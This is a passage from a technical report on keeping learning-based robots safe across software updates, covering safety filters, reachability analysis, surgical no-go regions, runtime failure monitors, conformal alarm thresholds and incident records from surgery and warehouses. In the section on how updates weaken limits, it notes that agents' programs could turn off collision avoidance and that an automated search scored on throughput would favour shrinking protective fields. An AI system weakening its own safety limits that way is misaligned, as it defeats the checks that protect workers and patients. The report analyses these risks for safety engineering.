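When the policy was trained on direct paths, the filter pushed the arm into positions that were not in its training data, and the policy often failed there. Varying the demonstrations helped, even without adding more of them. The filter was still needed, because with it off, policies trained on varied demonstrations collided in 20% to 35% of attempts at the sponge task, and more often when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

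Twenty clean attempts in one setting are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%, so the 100% figures are less conclusive than they look. But the results do show that makers should test each candidate update with the filter switched on, because an update that scores well without the filter may leave the robot stuck for much of its time in use.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis finds in advance the states from which a robot can no longer avoid harm. Engineers mark the failure states, such as touching a shelf. A program then works backwards from these and adds every state from which the worst disturbance the analysis allows for, such as a slippery floor, would make the robot fail whatever its controller did. The remaining states form the safe set. Any policy may control the robot within that set, but at its edge a safety controller takes over and chooses the action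 that best keeps the robot out of danger.

A robot that can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 0.8 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so at that speed it cannot avoid a wall 0.7 metres ahead. At 1 metre per second it could stop in time, but a fixed boundary on the floor would not account for the difference in speed.

The method's main weakness is how much calculation it needs. With 100 values each for two position coordinates, speed and heading, there are 100 million combinations to check. A six-jointed arm, with an angle and a speed for each joint, would have 10²⁴. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model or approximate the answer, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the simplification or approximation is.

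### No-go regions in surgery

A no-go region is a volume that a surgical instrument may not enter. Before a knee operation, a surgeon can mark on a scan which bone to remove and which ligaments and nerves to spare. The team then registers the scan to the patient by locating known points on the bone, so the robot's software can map the marked regions onto the patient. As the cutter nears a boundary, the robot resists the surgeon's hand or stops the cutter.

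The boundary needs a margin for error and delay. Suppose the registration may be wrong by 1 millimetre and the measured position of the cutter by 0.5 millimetres. If the cutter moves at 20 millimetres per second and the system takes 50 milliseconds to react, the cutter travels another millimetre in that time. The boundary must then lie at least 2.5 millimetres from the nerve, plus the braking distance. A new policy that moves the cutter twice as fast needs another millimetre, which may be more than the anatomy allows.

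Bone suits this method because it keeps its shape and the team can attach a tracker to it. Soft tissue moves when the patient breathes and when the surgeon cuts, so the no-go region has to move with it, and software has to recognise the tissue to follow it. Lee and colleagues found that makers of cleared robots already report using machine learning to match anatomy to the robot's coordinates. An update to that software could shift every no-go region at once without anyone redrawing a boundary.

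### Harm that stays inside the limits

The first premise, that all harm lies outside known limits, is the weakest. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must cut the cystic duct but not the common bile duct, which it joins. Both ducts lie where the instruments have to work, and cutting either takes a similar force. A robot that confuses them can do serious harm without exceeding any speed, force or position limit. Enforcing a limit against cutting the common bile duct would require recognising the duct, which the robot failed to do.

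In maintenance, harm often comes from something the robot failed to do. Suppose a bolt needs 40 newton metres, the wrench has an upper limit of 50, and a new policy stops at 25 to save time. The bolt is left loose even though the robot stayed within its limit. The maker could add a lower limit and keep the panel out of service until every bolt reaches 40. That would catch this fault but not every loose bolt. Most of the tightening torque goes into overcoming friction, so a bolt with a damaged thread can reach 40 while barely clamping. A runtime monitor might detect an odd torque curve, but only an inspection could show that the joint holds.

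Limits work best in the warehouse, where collisions are the main danger, but a policy that triggers them often creates other risks. Suppose a gripper drops its box in one of every 10,000 sudden stops. If each of the 1,000 arms stops suddenly twice a day, the fleet drops 73 boxes a year. A faster policy with a larger protective field might stop each arm 20 times a day, which would raise the total to 730 boxes a year. Workers would also have to restart the arms more often, and Fogliazza and colleagues saw the most dangerous situations during and after emergency states.

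Frequent stops also create pressure to relax the limits. In a survey of German system integrators cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. To recover some of the lost time, Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked around two working cells over several shifts, replayed those movements against different field sizes, and recommended the size that would lose the least time to stops and slow running. In one cell the proposed radius fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

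This was a responsible way to shrink a field, because the separation formula still had to hold and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal before anyone applied it. Still, the researchers could not recruit any company beyond the first two, partly because changing an approved safety concept means repeating the risk assessment. That reluctance sacrifices some productivity, but it also prevents a manager from shrinking the field every time output drops. It would not restrain an automated search. If the search is scored on boxes per hour and can edit the field, it will favour smaller fields, so the maker has to block it from editing the field.

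### How an update can weaken a limit

The frozen movement limits in ENPIRE satisfy the third premise while the search runs. Freezing the limits doesn't make them correct, though, and some commands available to the agents make it less clear which limits are fixed. Software sets the gripper's torque limit, so an assessor would want to know who can raise it. In a separate simulated benchmark, the agents' programs could turn off the motion planner's collision avoidance.

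That command is useful because a robot that avoids all contact can't press a button or close a drawer. Xiao and colleagues reserve it for short, deliberate contacts and for known errors in the collision model. But if the policy decides when the limit applies, the limit is no longer independent of the policy. On a working robot, a separate controller could allow contact only in certain places and at low speed and force.

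An update can also weaken a limit without changing it. For example, a camera above the pallet may be used to stop the robot when a person is nearby. If an updated policy lifts large boxes higher, the boxes may block the camera's view. The camera, its software and the stop mechanism would be unchanged and would still pass their old tests.

The problem grows when the limits depend on learned perception. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AEGIS, in which an AI model identifies the most dangerous obstacle in the scene. Other software locates the obstacle with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it, and a barrier function keeps the gripper's ellipsoid from touching the obstacle's. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right one and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects.

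They tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the robot avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes, compared with 18.7% for the same policy without AEGIS. When it could also rotate, the figures were 68.9% and 17.1%. The remaining collisions came mainly from perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. Sometimes a part of the arm that the barrier did not cover hit something. AEGIS greatly reduces collisions, but a protective stop that failed in a fifth of cases would be too unreliable to use. Huang and colleagues had no collisions with the same perception method, but most of their tests involved only one obstacle.

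Some harms can't be described by a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies a robot arm that can spill a bag's contents when lifting it, and learns the barrier from camera images because no simple equation describes spilling. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people and set the arm's permitted speed. In both cases, retraining the perception network changes the limit. To keep the limit fixed while the control policy changes, the maker would have to freeze that network and assess it as part of the safety function.

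### Updating the safe set during operation

Limits can't always stay fixed. If a robot picks up an unfamiliar load or meets a wet floor, its old safe set can include states that are no longer safe. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Rai, Meier and Shih, 2020) starts with a cautious safe set and revises it as the robot gathers data about how it moves.

The revision has to be quick. *Updating Safety Online*, a lecture by Bajcsy on robot safety, gives computation times for a vehicle described by its position, speed and heading. Calculating its unsafe states from scratch took 51.7 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel over 50 metres. Starting from the previous answer cut the time to 12.5 seconds, and recalculating only the states affected by new observations cut it to 0.9 seconds. Starting from the previous answer can make the safe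 set too small but not too large, so any error is cautious. The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the surroundings moves and that the robot correctly perceives everything in view.

The system in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets a person add limits by speaking. An AI model finds the object or area in the camera image, the software marks the corresponding part of the floor as forbidden, and the reachability program updates the safe set. In one test, a small wheeled robot avoided an area behind caution tape and reached its goal in 26 seconds. With a planner that did not account for the tape, the robot drove through the area and took 18 seconds.

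The wording of the command affected the size of the forbidden area. In a simulated home gym, "floor mat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the true size, and the vaguer "exercise station" produced one four times too large. The first error is smaller but more worrying, because it can leave part of the real hazard unmarked.

A maker could let anyone on the warehouse floor add a forbidden area immediately but require an authorised person to remove or shrink one. This rule would prevent a misunderstood command from giving the robot access to a dangerous area. The robot could still enter a newly forbidden area if it was already too close to avoid it. In the simulated gym, updating the safe set took about 3 seconds. When the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could not avoid the area completely, and the safety controller could only get it out as fast as possible.

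## Detecting failures while the robot is working

A robot can cut the wrong duct or leave a bolt loose without exceeding any limit on speed, force or position. To catch such mistakes, a maker can add a runtime monitor, software that tracks the robot as it works and raises an alarm or stops it when failure seems likely. Most monitors learn what normal work looks like from earlier runs, so an update to the control policy can make the monitor unreliable.

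### Failure, anomaly and unfamiliar input

A failure is an attempt in which the robot does not complete its task or causes harm. An anomaly is a departure from how successful attempts usually go, such as an odd force or a long pause. An unfamiliar input is a sensor reading unlike those in the policy's training data. The pallet arm can have any one of these without the other two:

- The arm lifts an ordinary brown box, moves it smoothly and sets it on the wrong conveyor. This is a failure, although the images and the movement look normal.
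- A worn bearing makes a motor draw more current than usual, but the camera images look normal and the box arrives undamaged. This is only an anomaly.
- A supplier switches to purple boxes, which never appeared in training, and the arm handles them as well as the brown ones. Only the input is unfamiliar.

Most monitors measure anomalies or unfamiliar inputs and treat them as signs of failure, which can cause many false alarms. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) simulated two robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robots succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three detectors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every successful attempt.

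### How monitors score a run

A typical monitor calculates a score each time the policy plans its next movements, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score can measure how unusual the robot's observations are. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a system called FAIL-Detect. Its most reliable score comes from a network trained, on successful runs only, to turn observations into numbers resembling random noise around zero. Unusual observations tend to produce numbers farther from zero, so the monitor adds up their squares. The maker needs no recordings of failures, but a harmless change, such as boxes in a new color, could set off the alarm.

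A policy that keeps changing its plan may also be failing. A policy may plan 16 movements, carry out eight and then plan again, so part of the new plan covers the same moments as the old one. Sentinel, a monitor built by Agia and colleagues, measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. An arm that wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon gets a high score. This check caught only 44% of failures in which the robot steadily did the wrong thing, because consistent plans don't produce a high score.

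Sentinel therefore also sends video to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing. Together the two checks caught 93% of the steady failures. The model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to respond. Newer models may be faster, but a delay that long is acceptable only when a robot is stuck, not when it is about to hit something.

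*SAFE* (2025), the best-known monitor of that year, uses the numbers inside the policy's network just before it outputs a movement. The paper reports that these numbers become similar when a policy is failing, even on different tasks. A small network can learn this pattern from successful and failed runs, and it adds less than a millisecond to each step. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better version of *SAFE* gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. For the tests on a real arm, the team collected 780 runs, half of them failures.

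Several monitors build on this work. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to locate the moment when a failure begins, and *SAFECAST* (2026) prepares the monitor for changed surroundings while keeping the policy fixed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three high readings in a row, so that one odd reading does not stop the robot. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor keep learning from the outcome of every run.

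### What the tests found

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant surgical test of a failure monitor. The monitor learns how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands, and its score rises when the real image changes differently. They tested it on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two real ones, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube.

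| Study | Test | Failures detected | False alarms | When the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | Real robot pushing a chair, 20 runs | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds into the run on average |
| Xu and colleagues | Real arms folding a towel and wiping up a spill | About 74% balanced accuracy | Included in that figure | Usually before a successful run would have ended |
| Huang and colleagues | Four surgical tasks, 400 runs | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 seconds after the failure began, on average |
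| Jadhav and colleagues | Ten long simulated tasks | 48% | 7.3% | Counts only alarms before the shortest successful run would have ended |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. A figure of 74% could mean that it catches 74% of failures and interrupts 26% of successful runs. Xu and colleagues took the best of several scores for each test, so a maker who has to choose one beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

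The surgical result depends heavily on the camera. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of failures, but with a fixed camera it caught only 46.2%. The team caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper. With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. Even a delay of 0.98 seconds is long in surgery, because an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels almost 2 centimetres in that time. The monitor might therefore limit the damage from a slipping grip, but it would not prevent a wrong cut.

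Industrial tests are less encouraging for maintenance robots, whose small mistakes can be serious. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) describes detectors that use signals such as force. In polishing, they reliably caught only severe failures. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a monitor for eight kinds of fault in a soldering robot. The developers tested the monitor only after the robot's 108-motor factory run, so the run doesn't show how the monitor performs in production.

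A monitor can also achieve a high detection rate by waiting until a run has lasted longer than successful runs do. Suppose every successful run ends within 20 seconds and every failed run continues to a 60-second time limit. A timer that raises an alarm at 21 seconds would then catch every failure with no false alarms. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a timer with FIPER, a monitor that combines unusual observations with uncertainty about the next actions. The timer matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On Push-T, it scored 97.1%, compared with FIPER's 71.2%.

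When Li and colleagues then counted only runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy on Push-T fell to 53.3%, close to guessing. FIPER did better on some other tasks, and the clock never significantly beat it on a measure that rewards early alarms. A maker comparing monitors should therefore include a clock and measure the delay from the start of the failure, as Huang and colleagues did.

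### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from past successful runs. The maker records the highest score in each of n successful runs and sorts these from lowest to highest. To allow false alarms in at most a share α of future successful runs, the maker uses the score in position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Huang and colleagues used 19 runs for each task and allowed 5% false alarms, so k = 20 × 0.95 = 19. If the 19 scores ranged from 2.1 to 6.8, the threshold would be the highest, 6.8. If the next successful run comes from the same process as those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 6.8. With only five past runs, the lowest false alarm rate the method could guarantee would be 1 in 6, or about 17%.

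Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary during a run, because some stages of a task normally score higher than others. For towel folding, they used 7 successful runs to find the average score at each moment and 23 more to decide how far above that average to set the threshold.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It is also an average over all the sets of past runs the maker could have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the threshold is low enough to give an actual false alarm rate above 10%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, the maker would need 59 runs, and would again set the threshold at the highest score.

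### Why the guarantee lapses after an update

The calculation works only if past and future runs come from the same process, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. An update changes the process. Suppose version 31 of the pallet arm's policy moves faster, and half of its successful runs now peak above 7.0. At least half of them would then set off an alarm at the old threshold of 6.8. If version 31 moved more smoothly instead, its scores might fall so far that even a run with a dropped box stayed below 6.8. Workers would quickly notice the extra alarms, but they could easily take a lack of alarms as a sign that the robot had improved.

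Changes in the robot's surroundings have a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel or used one of a new colour, thresholds set in the familiar setting sometimes flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

One way to keep using old data is to raise the threshold by the most that the update could have changed the scores. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for a robot moving among others that react to it:

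new threshold = old threshold + β × largest change in the policy's actions

Here β limits how strongly a change in the robot's actions can affect the score. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin. For a retrained network that works from camera images, it would be very hard to justify a value for β, and a cautious guess would raise the threshold so far that the monitor would miss real failures.

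The maker can also give more weight to old runs that resemble the new policy's. According to *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), this works if the update changes how often situations and actions arise but not what follows from them. The old data must also cover everything the new policy does. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says the weights are hard to calculate for data with many dimensions, which would include camera images.

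Sometimes a monitor stops giving failed runs higher scores than successful ones, and then no new threshold can repair it. Jadhav and colleagues tested a frozen monitor on 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. On the task it had learned from, the monitor gave the failed run the higher score in 62% of comparisons between a failed and a successful run. After a switch of task and policy version, this fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. Task and network weights changed together, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall an update alone would cause. But a monitor that reads a policy's internal features is clearly vulnerable to updates, because retraining changes those features.

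The paper's monitor recalculates its last layer after every run and reached 65.6%. In the first ten runs after a switch, it did no better than the frozen monitor, so it would give little protection when a new version is least tested. It also did worse than the frozen monitor when nothing had changed. Because a monitor that keeps learning also changes, its maker has to record its versions alongside those of the policy.

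### What recalibration costs

The formula gives the smallest number of successful runs needed if the maker discards the old runs and recalibrates at every release. The last column assumes one pallet arm making 500 picks an hour.

| False alarms allowed | Successful runs per release | Runs per year with weekly releases | Time per release for one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 988 | 2 minutes |
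| 1% | 99 | 5,148 | 12 minutes |
| 0.1% | 999 | 51,948 | 2 hours |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | About 5.2 million | 200 hours |

A 5% false alarm rate would be useless in a warehouse, because each arm would have 25 false alarms an hour. At 0.001%, the whole fleet of 1,000 arms would have about 100 a day. Ten arms could collect the runs needed for calibration in one 20-hour day, so a warehouse can recalibrate every week.

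For surgical robots, even the first row would require many attempts. The policies that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded in 50% to 100% of attempts, so collecting 19 successes on each of the four tasks would take about 110 attempts per release, or 5,700 a year. A team can make these attempts on artificial tissue, but the guarantee then applies only to artificial tissue. If an operation had 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful operations would have at least one false alarm.

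Recalibration still does not show that the monitor detects the new version's failures. To show 90% detection with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 failures, as in NASA's crack trials. If 1% of picks fail, the arm needs about 2,900 picks to produce 29 failures. Causing failures deliberately is quicker, but the surgical results suggest that such failures are easier to detect.

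### What should happen after an alarm

Stopping after every alarm can cost more than it saves. Suppose 5% of picks fail, stopping a failed pick early saves 20 seconds, and a false alarm wastes 40. The savings and losses are equal when false alarms interrupt a share f of successful picks:

0.05 × 20 = 0.95 × f × 40, so f = 2.6%

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version of this calculation for simulated robots that stop and start again after an alarm. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, false alarms were acceptable in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The calculation includes time and resets but not injuries. Many more false alarms are worth accepting if an early stop would prevent a serious injury and stopping is itself safe.

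They also restarted failed runs from saved points to see what could have rescued them. In 14 of one policy's 66 failures, the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on from one of these points. This rose to 34 when the robot could also pause, release what it was holding and back away. Under other conditions the same manoeuvre made success less likely, so makers should retest both the alarm and the robot's response to it after each update.

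A warehouse arm usually has time for a few cautious steps. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that pauses, then makes a small movement to free itself, then returns to a position from which it has succeeded before. If people are nearby, the pallet arm should stay stopped until they leave. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a robot collides and how often it uses each fallback, because a robot that constantly stops may be safe but useless.

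*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the term minimum risk condition for a state in which the remaining risk is limited and acceptable, such as a car parked at the roadside. In surgery, the safest response to a failure depends on what the instrument is doing. A robot that has not yet touched tissue can withdraw. One that is holding a bleeding vessel closed should maintain the same force until the surgeon takes over, because letting go would be worse.

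*Physical AI* notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if a person cannot take over before the safety margin runs out. If the surgeon needs ten seconds to reach the console and understand the problem, the robot must hold the vessel safely for longer than that. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) adds that if a handover fails, the robot must remain in a safe state and alert the operator. Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work, so their results cover only the alarm.

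The closest evidence for maintenance robots comes from *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026). Compared with retreating, holding still reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points with no measurable gain in safety, and making only the smallest correction to the robot's movement, as a control barrier function does, raised the hazard rate by 9 to 14 points.

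Retreating halfway through a repair can also cause problems. A robot that stops while drilling an aircraft panel may leave the bit stuck, and one that withdraws leaves an unfinished hole. The robot should back out along the path it took in and record the panel as unfinished, so that nobody returns the panel to service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated automatic attempts, partly because wear builds up. A robot that makes three attempts at the same hole may eventually report success but leave the hole too wide.

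## Incident records and tracing harm to a software version

Suppose version 31 of the pallet arm's control policy swings the gripper slightly wider than version 30, and the gripper hits a worker. This is an incident, an event in which a robot's work causes injury or damage. If the worker had moved away in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A latent defect may not look like either at first, because the robot logs the task as a success.

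A maker that updates its robots every week needs to know which software version was running when each incident occurred. Most incident records were designed for other purposes and do not include it.

### From the event to the record

After the collision, the night supervisor fills in an injury form with the date, the injured body part and the words "struck by robot". The employer adds it to the site's injury log, and in national statistics it appears only as a warehouse injury. The software version is recorded only in the arm's own log, which may keep detailed sensor data for just a few days. If the maker's investigator arrives a week later, the arm has already been updated to version 32.

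The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci X (IS4200) and Xi (IS4000) systems* (2022) describes a fault in which a surgeon could press the pedal for one instrument and a different instrument would deliver the electrical energy. If that instrument's tip were not touching tissue, it would burn nothing and the event would be a near miss. The fault required two energy instruments on the robot, only one of them connected to its generator, and a particular sequence of pedal presses. The recall lists software version P10 and 162 affected products, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". Intuitive Surgical, the maker, corrected the fault with another software upgrade.

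Engineers can trace a fault triggered by a particular pedal sequence to a software version by repeating the sequence on the old and new software. They have no equivalent test for a policy that hits people slightly more often than the previous one.

In an example of a latent defect, a robot drills a hole slightly too wide in an aircraft panel in March. In November, a mechanic finds a crack beside the hole and records the panel, the position and the length of the crack. The March work order may identify the robot, but with weekly updates, its software has gone through about 35 more versions. Unless someone kept a dated list of installed versions, the maker cannot tell which one the robot was running when it drilled the hole. If an inspection robot was thought to have missed the crack in March, that would be even harder to investigate, because the crack might not have existed then. Only the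 stored ultrasonic signals from the inspection could show whether it did.

### What surgical reports show

Surgery has the best public records of the three fields. The FDA collects reports of suspected device problems in a database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used a text-analysis program to study 10,624 MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed over 1.7 million robotic operations in that period. In 1,557 cases, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Another 1,078 reports, including 52 injuries and two deaths, concerned instruments that moved without a command, failed to respond or otherwise operated in unintended ways.

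When a death or injury is reported, the robot did not necessarily cause it. For half of the 86 deaths up to 2012, the reporters cited the inherent risks of surgery, and for almost a third they gave no cause. Malfunctions contributed to 62% of the injuries that Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed, often along with other causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that staff could not clear. The team had too little training to handle the failure, and the surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic method. The operation ran very long and the patient was hurt. An investigator could reasonably blame the component, the training or the surgeon's decision.

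*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations between January 2015 and June 2025. The reports included 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 83.4 injuries and deaths combined in the earlier study by Alemzadeh and colleagues. The drop may partly reflect changes in reporting habits, so it isn't firm evidence that the robots have become safer. The earlier study partly attributed a sudden rise in reports of broken instruments after mid-2012 to a change in how the manufacturer reported them.

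Other sources suggest that MAUDE contains only a fraction of the malfunctions. In *AUA 2025*, Pham (2025) describes an analysis of Intuitive's own data on 1,835,192 operations in 2022. In *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery*, Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues (2026) counted malfunctions at their hospital in Japan after a robot shut down mid-operation and the team had to finish without it.

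| Source | Events | Per 100,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, MAUDE | Malfunctions | 460 |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, average of hospitals' own studies | Malfunctions | 3,000 |
| Hsieh and Huang, MAUDE | Reports of all kinds | 420 |
| Pham, maker's data | Operations with at least one system alert | 2,450 |
| Kizaki and colleagues, one hospital | Malfunctions, mostly of instruments | 7,800 |

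The rows do not count the same things, since a system alert may be trivial and a hospital may log a worn instrument that nobody would report to a regulator. Abandoned operations are easier to compare, with 70 per 100,000 in the maker's data and 2.1 in MAUDE. Different definitions may explain part of that gap, but anyone relying on the public reports to notice a bad update would have a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

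The records are also incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. The event date was missing from 32% of them, so an investigator could not even work out the software version from release dates. Two reports listed a death, but the text of both indicated that it was unrelated to the device. In another case, the maker of a heart-scan analysis reported an injury after a false negative, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

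The categories also do not separate software faults from other causes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts device problems into 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software. A reporter can choose it only after recognising that software was at fault. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, a study of joint-replacement robots, lists only 7 of 139 reports under software or computer failure. Another 18 were under "output problem" and 29 were unclassified, and software could have caused any of these. Becker's Spine Review's *Spine robots’ hidden costs* reports that precision problems made up 66.4% of complications in FDA reports on two spine robots. A screw can end up in the wrong place because of a software fault or because someone bumped the tracker.

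### Comparing reports before and after an update

The best-known attempt to connect harm with a software change concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which is not a robot. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head, but the surgeons move the instruments themselves. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale.

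According to a Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Since then it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing, and one lawsuit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the change.

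Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the alleged injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, which is about nine times as many per year. Interpreting that rise requires knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. Integra is right that a single report can't establish a cause, but its reply doesn't explain why the number rose. The rise is a good reason to examine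 the software but only weak evidence that the software was responsible.

Knowing the number of operations solves part of the problem. *Early clinical evaluation of the Hugo robotic-assisted surgery (RAS)* (Shepherd, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) covers a London hospital's first 50 prostate operations with Hugo, a surgical robot made by Medtronic. The robot failed temporarily four times, and staff fixed each failure with a ten-minute reboot. After a software update at about the 30th operation, there were no more failures and far fewer alarms interrupted the surgeons.

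Shepherd and colleagues observe that the failures seemed to end around the time of the update, but the last one happened in the 19th operation, about 11 operations earlier. If four failures fell at random among 50 operations, all four would be in the first 30 about 12% of the time, so the absence of later failures is weak evidence that the update helped. All four would be in the first 20 only 2% of the time, which suggests that something improved before the update. The surgeons were gaining experience and had begun to position the arms more flexibly. The drop in alarms fits the timing of the update much better, though the study gives no counts. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* also credits a March 2024 update with fixing many of Hugo's alarm and arm-collision errors.

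### Collisions and strain in warehouses

US warehouse injuries nearly doubled, from 42,500 to over 80,500, while the number of warehouses grew by only 14%, according to Labor Department figures quoted by Occupational Health & Safety (2026). These figures don't distinguish injuries involving robots from other injuries. The number of warehouses is a poor measure of exposure, because larger warehouses employ more people.

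Comparisons of warehouses with and without robots are more informative, but their results conflict. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised by Engadget, found 50% more serious injuries at Amazon's warehouses with robots than at those without between 2016 and 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% higher than at the other sites. Amazon, however, reports that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that led to lost working time in 2022.

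The most careful study, *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024), associates robots with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025), an account of the same research, describes severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties. If the earlier investigations counted injuries leading to lighter duties as serious, the results may conflict less than they seem to.

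Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. Workers at robotic sites described pick rates two to three times higher than elsewhere. Carrier Management (2020), reporting on Reveal's findings, puts the rate at about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones. An injury caused by that pace, such as a strained shoulder, may not involve any contact with a robot.

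None of these figures counts robot collisions separately, so they can't show whether a new control policy makes an arm more likely to hit someone. They do show that an update can harm people without a collision. If version 31 raises the pallet arm's output from 500 to 550 boxes an hour, the people next in line must handle 400 more boxes in an eight-hour shift. If one of them develops a sprain over two months, the arm would run eight or nine versions in that time, and neither the robot's log nor the injury form would link the sprain to any of them.

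### How little maintenance records contain

There is no public evidence comparable to MAUDE for estimating how often maintenance robots' work later fails. Injury statistics would miss most faulty work, because a badly drilled hole doesn't injure anyone on the day it is drilled. When a part fails, the owner's records may describe it thoroughly without mentioning that a robot worked on it. The lack of reported failures is therefore not evidence that robot repairs are safe.

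The closest documented case concerns the maintenance of a surgical robot. Bent ball screws, which help move an instrument along the robot's arm, can eventually break. After failures led to a corrective programme in 2022, Intuitive introduced a test to find affected arms. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) reports that, because of a software error, the test did not alert service technicians when an arm failed it, so arms that had failed remained in clinical use. The recall began in November 2025 and covered 219 products. The record gives a software error as the reason for the recall, but its entry for the software version is "N/A".

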